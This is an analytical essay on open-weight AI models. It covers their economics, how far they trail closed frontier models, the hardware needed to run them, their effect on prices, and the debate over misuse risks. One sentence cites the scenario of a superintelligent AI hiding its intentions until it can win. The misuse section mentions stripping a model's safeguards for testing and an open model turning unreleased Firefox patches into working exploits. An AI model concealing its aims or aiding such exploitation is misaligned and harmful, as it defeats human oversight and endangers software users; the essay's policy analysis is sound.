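When Covenant AI left Bittensor, it kept its model but lost its income and the network through which people had lent it their computers. Some critics of released weights and decentralized training think most people who hold a model are in a similar position, because power in AI comes largely from things other than weights. Other critics worry that free models will have large effects, either by ruining the companies that pay for new ones or by equipping criminals and dictatorships along with everyone else.

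### Chips, data and customers

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the first complaint in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in November 2024. They divided AI systems into models, data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power, and asked what openness changes in each. They granted that people can inspect, reuse and extend an open model. But the model doesn't come with the machines needed to serve it to millions of people, or the data and paid labour needed to make another, and a few large companies still control most of these. Giving things away can even strengthen those companies. Developers who learn Meta's PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, both free frameworks for building AI, produce work that fits easily into the systems of the company behind the framework.

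Widder and colleagues' paper came out shortly before Chinese developers became the main source of strong open-weight models, and later evidence supports only part of it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes five years of Hugging Face downloads across 851,000 models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Developers outside the top 20 have since raised their share from about 20% to more than half, so control over the models themselves has become less concentrated. But disclosure of training data has fallen. Models whose makers disclosed available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025. Download counts also don't show whose machines run the models, which matters more to Widder and colleagues' argument.

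*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese open models to the cheap telecom equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to developing countries on state credit. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, argues that a country can keep a weight file forever but still needs chips, cloud services and trained engineers, and has to go back to the developer for the next release. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have downloaded DeepSeek without American approval, but its choice of chips left it exposed to both China and the United States.

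Skills can also tie customers to a supplier. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of a company that adapts a developer's AI for its own users. Practice lowers the company's cost of adapting that particular AI, which gives the company a reason to stay with the developer even when a rival arrives.

The usual reply is that a customer doesn't need complete independence to restrain a supplier. In the earlier example, the rule for the most a lab can charge, p ≤ c + (V − W), gave a limit of $30 for a model worth $100. If the owners of chips and data centres push the cost of using the released model up from $10 to $40, the lab can charge up to $60, which is twice as much but still well below $100. The restraint disappears only when c reaches W, the $80 that the released model is worth, because nobody would then have a reason to use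 it.

Sharma's own historical example supports this reply. Ethiopia let ZTE build its national network in 2006, lost much of its leverage, and split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to get some back. Having two suppliers helped even though both were Chinese. Sharma also concedes that dependence on Chinese models is shallow for now, because moving one to American chips takes days. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, argues similarly that software companies may be able to keep frontier labs out of their business if they have competitive models of their own.

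The reply is weaker where one company sells both the closed model and the machines that would run a free rival to that model. Google, for instance, sells both and could gain from raising c.

Decentralized training addresses one part of the complaint, the ownership of machines, but does so incompletely because most of the pooled GPUs come from Nvidia. A network would also still have to find customers.

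### Who pays if the weights are free

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, called open weights an insurance policy in March. But in a July post on X about Kimi K3, quoted in full in Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI. He thought a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good.

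The reasoning seems to extend Pluralis's worry that competition among hosts leaves no money to repay training. If a free model is as good as a lab's own, the lab also has to cut its prices and can't recover its costs. Investors then stop paying for new models, and only governments can afford to take over. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* calls this weakening of private incentives a classic "appropriability problem".

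Ball said that every advocate of open weights he had met ultimately concedes that it ends this way. When he was in government, so-called accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. They wanted startups to train models there at a subsidy and give them away. Some advocates say much the same in public. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models need public infrastructure, because few organizations can supply the computing power, post-training and oversight that make a model useful. But they want public institutions to complement open models, which is far short of a state monopoly.

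Ball works for OpenAI, whose profits depend on people paying for closed models, so he has an interest here, although OpenAI soon signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. He had expressed a milder version of this view in the March conversation on Interconnects, where he called a global consortium that builds models a "socialist outcome" and said that a world of interchangeable models would be bleak.

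Stout (2026) answered that "a commodity is not communism" in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay for the policy site Truth on the Market. Economists call something a public good if people can't be kept from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Stout points out that the state doesn't have to provide every public good. Private companies and volunteers supply open-source software. Linux, a free operating system, became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, and the profits moved to other products.

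Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026), in *America Should Out-Open China*, made the same comparison for Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. Ball replied that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. They answered that the internet also needed vast investment in cables and data centres, but its protocols still stayed open.

Artzi explains that Linux is a poor guide to this question because open-source software depends on labour that engineers are free to donate, while training a model also takes hardware and electricity that somebody has to pay for. The internet comparison addresses the size of that expense, but a company that lays a cable can refuse to connect people who don't pay, and a company that publishes its weights gives up most of that power. It may keep a little through a licence like the one Moonshot uses for Kimi K3. Sharma says that Moonshot's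 revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since that model's release.

Stout also accuses Ball of contradicting himself. If the frontier is steep and valuable, customers will keep paying for it, and free models that trail it can't destroy the investment. If free models are complete substitutes, the frontier wasn't worth its premium. This argument is correct for a single moment. When hosts and labs have the same running costs, the most a lab can earn from a customer above those costs is V − W, the value of its lead, which can't be both large and zero.

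A new model's advantage over the best free one can be large at first and zero a few months later, though, so part of Ball's argument still holds. A lab might spend $10 billion developing a model that is worth $2 billion a month more to its users than the best free one. If a free equivalent takes twelve months to appear, the lab can earn up to $24 billion and the investment pays off. If it takes four months, the lab can earn at most $8 billion and loses money, even though people would go on benefiting from the model for years. A frontier model can therefore be valuable even if free models soon replace it fully. The lab's return can fall below the cost of development while the benefit to everyone else is still far above it.

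*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a similar effect in a calibrated model of the market. Over its sample, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the market model, this narrowing roughly doubles the competitive pressure on every closed developer and increases the difference between what closed models earn and what they are worth to society.

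Customers are still far from fully replacing closed models with open ones. *Kimi*, by the investment firm Wing, reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, a service that passes requests to many models, but received under 4% of the spending. Customers were therefore paying about ten times as much per token for closed models. These figures cover only one service, and open models' share of its tokens had nearly tripled in two months, but they suggest that free models had not destroyed the frontier labs' revenue. Thompson adds that Anthropic and OpenAI probably have among the lowest costs for work of frontier quality. If so, they could make a profit even when a free model gives equally good answers, because the hosts of that model would have to charge more to cover their costs.

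Lambert, writing about Kimi K3 in July, agreed with Ball that open models reduce the labs' profits and make it harder for them to raise money. He didn't think the effect was strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He also thought some slowing would be good, because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves less power with a few labs. People who want open models to act as a check on the labs may therefore see lower investment at the frontier as partly a success.

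The weakest step in Ball's argument is the one from lower profits to state provision. It requires that nobody except the state has a reason to pay for models. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) doubts that released models pay for themselves, but it notes that Nvidia gains from funding models that run on its chips. Governments are already paying for some models, such as K2-Horizon, which came from a university in the United Arab Emirates. But several governments that each fund a model anyone can download have much less control over users than one government that runs the only service.

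If Pluralis's unextractable design worked, it would answer Ball's objection better than released weights do, because the network could charge for its models without backing from a state or a large company.

### Attackers can download them too

When Anthropic declined to sign the industry letter, many people concluded that it wanted a ban on open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in the company's July 2026 statement, which describes two dangers.

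Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He says whether the models are open is "irrelevant" to this danger. The worst model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army. His lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave in ways nobody intended. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because developers lose control of the copies.

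He asks for tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on huge numbers of another model's answers. He also wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He does not ask for a ban on open weights as a category or on American businesses using Chinese models. He points out that these businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

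By Amodei's own account, then, the argument that a powerful authoritarian state is dangerous is mostly about chips. It applies more directly to released weights when a government has no advanced lab, because that government could use a downloaded model for surveillance and no developer could cut it off.

The request for testing is harder to interpret because Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. A rule against releasing it would ban that model. Scott Alexander pointed this out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August. He wrote that Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Anthropic also sells closed models, and The Next Web quotes a critic who attributes its reluctance to commercial strategy. The law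 firm Mishcon de Reya finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

Alexander is neutral on open weights. He thinks they are the only way for an AI to be truly its user's property, and that they could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also expects them to be unsustainable, because anybody can retrain a downloaded model to hack. But he doesn't want AI safety advocates to campaign for a ban, because governments rarely act before a disaster and nearly always act after one. He would save the political effort for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

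He expects some warning before large-scale misuse, because AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorists so far have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He thinks a small attack that used AI would be enough to make governments ban everything.

The strongest objection, as Alexander admits, is that attacks may be too rare to provide the warning in time. If attempts come at random at an average rate of r a year, and t years pass between the twofold and thousandfold stages, the chance of no attempt in between is e^(−rt). With one year between the stages, that chance is about 61% if there is one attempt every two years, and about 2% if there are four a year. He expects AI to increase the number of attempts, which would make a warning more likely. A ban would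 still leave every earlier download in circulation, so waiting is safe only if those models are much less dangerous than the ones that would have followed.

Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need capable models too. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas free models that run locally might check them for phishing and signs of intrusion. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues compare restrictions on open models to the Clipper Chip, a US government plan for encryption with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Criminals would never have chosen to use it, so it would have weakened only law-abiding people's security. The Hugging Face break-in supports both arguments, since the attacking models belonged to a closed lab and the defenders needed an open one.

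This answer works much better for software than for biology. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can fix it and send the fix to everyone within days. Amodei's example is a virus that an attacker could make quickly from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to develop and distribute. Giving everyone the same model doesn't remove that difference. He therefore rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, and wants testing to determine whether it does for each kind of risk.

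Testing could settle much of this. Evaluators could remove a model's safeguards, as any downloader could, and measure how much more it helps people carry out an attack than the tools they already have. They could also give the same model to a team of defenders, which would address Stout's complaint that labs publicize attacks and neglect defence. Some of this testing already happens. Mowshowitz describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the open GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated network attack as a closed Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. But he knew of no standard biological testing for open models, the area where Amodei's argument most needs evidence.

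Testing a model cannot show how many people will try to misuse it, how quickly hospitals and software companies will respond, or how much risk is worth accepting for the freedom to own an AI. Mowshowitz estimated about a 10% chance that people would regret the release of Kimi K3 and about a 2% chance that it was a serious mistake. Two people could accept those estimates and still disagree about whether Moonshot should have released the model.

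Testing before release also requires someone to submit the model. Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review. Regulators could approach the company behind a decentralized run such as Pluralis-8B, but a network without an operator might have nobody who could submit the model or stop the training. Alexander objected to OpenAI's original plan for openness because he assumed that anyone with the model could become a frontier lab. He worries less now because people can use a released model but can't build a better one. Decentralized training is meant to let them build better models, which would remove that reassurance.

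## How close released weights come to the frontier, and who can run them

Most customers don't plan to improve on the model they download, as long as it is good enough for their work. By the earlier formula, a free model restrains a lab's prices only if V − W, the difference in value between the lab's model and the best released one, is small. Nobody can measure V − W directly, so researchers test open and closed models and estimate how many months the open ones are behind. Their main estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about seven.

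### Counting the months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the record score among closed models was not clearly higher. The lag was the time since that date. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

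The estimated lag depends on how Epoch defines catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from 18 November). On scores alone, it was at least five months behind. But the plausible range for its score ran from 148 to 159, so under the looser test it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, or even with later models, which would shrink the lag.

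Mozilla reached its figure of about 4.4 months from a different kind of data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6, this is about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted growth curves to METR's estimates and measured how far the open curve trails the closed one. The closed curve doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks

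2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open one manages about 7.

Mozilla also estimates that the open curve doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems doubtful, because Epoch's average lag rose from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and a small error in either growth rate would greatly change the forecast.

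*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the lag, based on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high and the release of the open model's weights. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

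Epoch found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), which put it six to seven months behind. Two closed models had already reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, and K3.1 Pro's weights weren't out yet.

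A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the answers differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure it at different times. An open model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Epoch averaged the lag over five months of this cycle, while Raschka's figure of 64 days is the lag at its shortest.

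The gap in points swings too. On 1 September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index. American labs then released several strong models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that the gap was 12 points by late October, and that Artificial Analysis expected the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to cut it back to three. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores as 55 for Kimi and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index between versions, which may account for some of the swing. Raschka chose the Progress Index to avoid that problem.

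Different tests also give different lags for the same model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) puts it 3.4 months behind, because its Intelligence Index score was level with GPT-5.4's. But CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found in its own evaluations that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old by then. CAISI thought its cybersecurity skills were closer to the frontier, at the level of Opus 4.6 from February. Epoch found the opposite pattern, with open models doing worse on cybersecurity than in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, a range wide enough to fit both findings and down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

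The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see a benchmark's questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch thinks this is probably because open-model developers tune their models harder to public tests. A customer's own work is in effect a private test, so the longer lag may be closer to what customers notice. When Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

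The gap also depends on the job. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 came first in developers' blind votes on website code and was nearly level with OpenAI's Sol on tasks in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap was much larger on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. That would matter to a law firm with huge case files, but probably not to a web designer.

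A lag in months is an imperfect guide to the gap in quality, because the frontier doesn't advance at a steady speed. In Raschka's figures, closed models rose 14 points in 84 days, from Ergo's level to Kimi's, then another 31 points in the next 93 days, to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368. A user three months behind in December was therefore missing about twice as many points as one three months behind in early September.

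### Models that labs keep to themselves

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test, and most include only closed models on general sale. Raschka and Epoch both warn that labs may have had better models in private. If a lab uses a model internally for two months before selling it, an open model that is three months behind the public version is five months behind the lab. Epoch also leaves out any model without enough public test results, which tends to exclude the models that labs restrict most.

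The public gap matters for a lab's power over prices, while the private gap matters for Zuckerberg's worst case, in which a lab keeps its best model for its own use. Outsiders can't measure the private gap, but it must be at least as large as the public one.

### Who uses released models

Open models can look dominant or marginal depending on what one counts. They look dominant on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models by tokens had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. In the same month, DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

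A large share of tokens can come from a small share of people. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents sent 79% of the tokens by November, up from 19% in December 2025. Agents are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, and they may reread their own work hundreds of times. One developer with a busy agent could use more tokens than thousands of people asking a chatbot occasional questions. Business Standard (2026) made the same point in July, noting that closed models still dominated everyday chatbot use.

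OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps, as well as businesses that use a hosting provider directly.

The figures are nearly reversed among American businesses that pay for access to models. Menlo Ventures estimates, as mentioned earlier, that three providers account for about 88% of use. The estimate covers only paid interfaces, so it leaves out businesses that run downloaded models on their own machines. Both sets of figures could be right, since OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch between models, while large companies often prefer a contract with one supplier.

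Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in May 2026. Among those adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of the open-model users had put one into production, meaning a working product, compared with 63% of closed-model users. These figures imply that about 40% of the developers adding AI had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one.

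The difference is largest in big organizations. SlashData found that production rates for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while those for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. Mozilla blames a lack of tools and support more than the models. Developers' answers mostly support this, since 27% complained about the cost of infrastructure or computing and 26% about security or compliance, but only 17% said the models performed too poorly. Mozilla's finding that open models often stall before production is more credible because it has long promoted open-source software.

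Open models earn much less than their share of use would suggest. Mozilla said in July that they had about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. If so, closed models earn about twelve times as much per unit of use, close to the ratio on Vercel's gateway. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* reports that closed models dominate, though "not necessarily because they're better".

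Revenue is a poor measure of how much people rely on open models, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home pays for a graphics card and electricity but nothing to the developer. The 4% is more useful as a warning that revenue may not fund the next model.

### Fitting a model into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, its user normally has to fit all the weights into the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. The space required, in gigabytes, is

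memory = N × b / 8

where N is the number of parameters in billions and b is the number of bits that store each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At 8 bits each they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and at 4 bits 1,400. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so this means rounding the weights, which usually makes the model slightly worse.

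Like K2-Horizon, Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic required but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters. For each of three model sizes, the table shows the smallest number of H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, that could hold the model. The size of GLM-5.2 comes from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | H200s at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H200s at 4 bits |
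|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 20 | 1,400 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 6 | 377 GB | 3 |
| A small model | 30 billion | 30 GB | 1 | 15 GB | 1 |

In practice, Kimi K3 needs more than the minimum number of chips. Ten H200s have 1,410 gigabytes of memory in total, which would leave only 10 for everything besides the weights, including the data the model stores for each conversation. The chips also usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic set-up is two servers for the 4-bit version and three for the 8-bit version. At the earlier price of $2.00 per GPU-hour, these would cost $32 and $48 an hour, or about $23,000 and $35,000 a month. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a single server of eight could run the 4-bit version, though each chip costs more to rent.

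A hobbyist can run a 30-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits, it fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and leaves 9 gigabytes free. In November, Willison (2026) was running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. In Mozilla's September 2026 figures, the best model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, while the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below.

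Storing a copy of Kimi K3 is far easier than running it. The 4-bit version fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and would take a little over three hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. A student or a village clinic could download it, but they would still have to rent machines to run it. They might be able to afford an hour at $32, but not a whole month. A company with 200 employees could afford to run it all month, at about $117 per employee a month.

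Most people who want to use one of the best released models will need a host or a rented server. They are protected from being cut off if they have many suppliers to choose from, ideally in more than one country. Only people who own enough chips, or who can make do with a small model, can continue without a supplier.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

That protection was tested in practice on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect at once and applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.

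Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, including American customers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not demanded a general shutdown.

Selected government organizations regained access first, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to them on 26 June. Four days later, the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a change that customers again had no say in. Anthropic announced that the model would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm.

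The order didn't affect anyone running a downloaded model. A hospital in Brazil with Qwen on its own servers, for example, could have kept using it throughout the eighteen-day shutdown. The choice of open models also improved on the fifth day, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any host sell access. Louie reports in *TAI #210* that several hosts had it online about a week later. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for Fable 5.

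Still, few customers can have needed GLM-5.2 to replace Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so hardly anyone had built a business on it. The order also did not cover Anthropic's older models. One of them, Opus 4.8, scored 56, so customers lost less by switching to that closed model than to GLM-5.2. Open weights would have mattered much more if the order had covered every American model, which is closer to what Ball says foreign officials fear, because GLM-5.2 would then have been about the best model left to them.

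A future order might also fall more heavily on foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for AI companies and their customers, advises them to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A lab with such controls could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, who would then have less reason to press for an end to the restrictions.

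Two weeks into the shutdown, Uren (2026) argued prematurely in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed the gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills matched those of a model from February, and in October the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was still below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. But in December the UK's AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks and reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it did about as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models the US government had tried to keep from foreigners in June. Anyone had been able to download K3.1 Pro since 4 November, less than five months after the order.

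## Whether released weights hold down prices

A free download that matches what a lab was selling a few months earlier should affect what the lab can charge. There is very good evidence that open models are cheap, but weaker evidence that they make closed models cheaper, because better hardware, better methods and competition among the closed labs were all pushing prices down at the same time.

### How a free model limits a price

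The argument has two steps, both introduced earlier. Competition among hosts pushes their price for a released model, h, towards the cost of serving it. That price then limits a closed lab, which keeps a customer only if its own price p satisfies

p ≤ h + d

where d is what the lab's better quality and service are worth to that customer. This is the earlier rule, p ≤ c + (V − W), rearranged so that d also covers things no benchmark measures, such as trust in the supplier and the trouble of switching.

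In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson compares open models to generic drugs. When a generic appears, the original manufacturer lowers its price towards the generic's and tries to earn more from newer treatments. Alderson thinks that if the labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch, especially those with less demanding work.

At August 2026 list prices, a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3 and $3.96 from DeepSeek V4-Pro at busy times, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels*. A customer who chooses Fable over the other two must therefore think it is worth at least $35 more per million output tokens than K3 and about $46 more than V4-Pro.

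But customers want finished work, and models use different numbers of tokens to produce it. If a model charges p per token, uses n tokens per attempt and succeeds in a share s of attempts, then a customer who keeps trying until it works pays on average

cost per completed task = p × n / s

The prices in this table are real, but the token counts and success rates are invented to show the effect.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
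|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $15 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| Attempts that succeed | 90% | 60% |
| Cost per completed task | $1.11 | $1.25 |

In this example, K3 is 70% cheaper than Fable per token but 13% more expensive per completed task, not counting what the customer pays people to check for failures. If the success rates were equal, K3 would cost more per completed task once it used more than 3.3 times as many tokens as Fable. For V4-Pro, the threshold is about 12.6 times. Comparing prices per token can therefore make the ceiling on a lab's prices look much lower than it is.

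### DeepSeek's arrival

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares R1's price of $0.55 per million input tokens with the $15 that OpenAI charged for its own reasoning model, o1. Du argues that nobody could have sold a reasoning model for $0.55 if such models were inherently expensive to run, so o1's price must have come mostly from a lack of competition.

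OpenAI responded within days. It had already planned to launch a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, in the following weeks, but giving it to free ChatGPT users too was a surprise, according to Latent Space's *Why o3-mini had to be free* (2025). In February, OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu both announced free access to their chatbots, which Caixin's *DeepSeek's Meteoric Rise Forces Baidu to Drop Chatbot Paywalls* (2025) presents as following DeepSeek's lead. Fortune (2025) points out that Baidu had other reasons too, since Alibaba and ByteDance were competing for its users.

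The timing strongly suggests that DeepSeek influenced these companies, but they were responding to a rival with a free chatbot, and DeepSeek might have had the same effect without releasing its weights. Public weights made the competition harder to end. By September 2025, 16 hosts were selling access to another DeepSeek model, V3, so customers could still have used it at a low price if DeepSeek had gone bankrupt or raised its own prices.

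OpenAI's largest price cut of that year is harder to attribute to DeepSeek. In June 2025 it cut the price of o3, its best reasoning model, by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. According to LatestLY, OpenAI said it had optimized its "inference stack", the software and machines that run the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* compares o3's price with that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model that had performed about as well for much less before the cut. Lower costs and competition from a closed model could explain the whole cut, and DeepSeek's R1 was already five months old.

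Some prices rose. In February 2025, a month after R1's release, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens, about 30 times GPT-4o's input price, and $150 per million output tokens. OpenAI evidently thought some customers would pay that even though R1 was famous and nearly free.

DeepSeek R1 did not shrink the closed labs' business. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that use of both open and closed models on OpenRouter rose sharply after R1's release. OpenAI also released its own open-weight models, the gpt-oss family, which gave hosting companies more models to offer.

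### Two studies of the market

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million input tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87% less. Up to 19 hosts sold the same open model, while closed models had few sellers, who didn't compete on price. All five services that offered Claude Sonnet 4, for example, charged the same price.

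This fits the first step of the argument, though the study's direct evidence for it is modest. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the number of hosts accounted for only about 5% of the variation in log price (a correlation of −0.23). Small models are also cheap to run, however many hosts sell them.

On the second step, Nagle and Yue say only that cheap open models "likely" constrain closed prices. They also calculated how much more users of open models would spend if those models disappeared and the users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The increase would be just 1.0–3.5% of all spending on OpenRouter, because many of them could switch to cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

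The calculation behind that small figure assumes that closed labs wouldn't change their prices if they lost their open competitors, which is the question at issue. Closed models took about 96% of the revenue. If losing the open competition let the labs raise prices by 10%, and customers bought as much as before, total spending would rise by 9.6%, several times more than Nagle and Yue's figure. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much open models restrain closed prices.

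It does show that many customers don't respond much to price. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding, and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. Yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Either GPT-4.1 has some value that the tests don't measure, or its users hadn't looked for an alternative. Either way, d was large enough for OpenAI to charge eleven times as much as the hosts.

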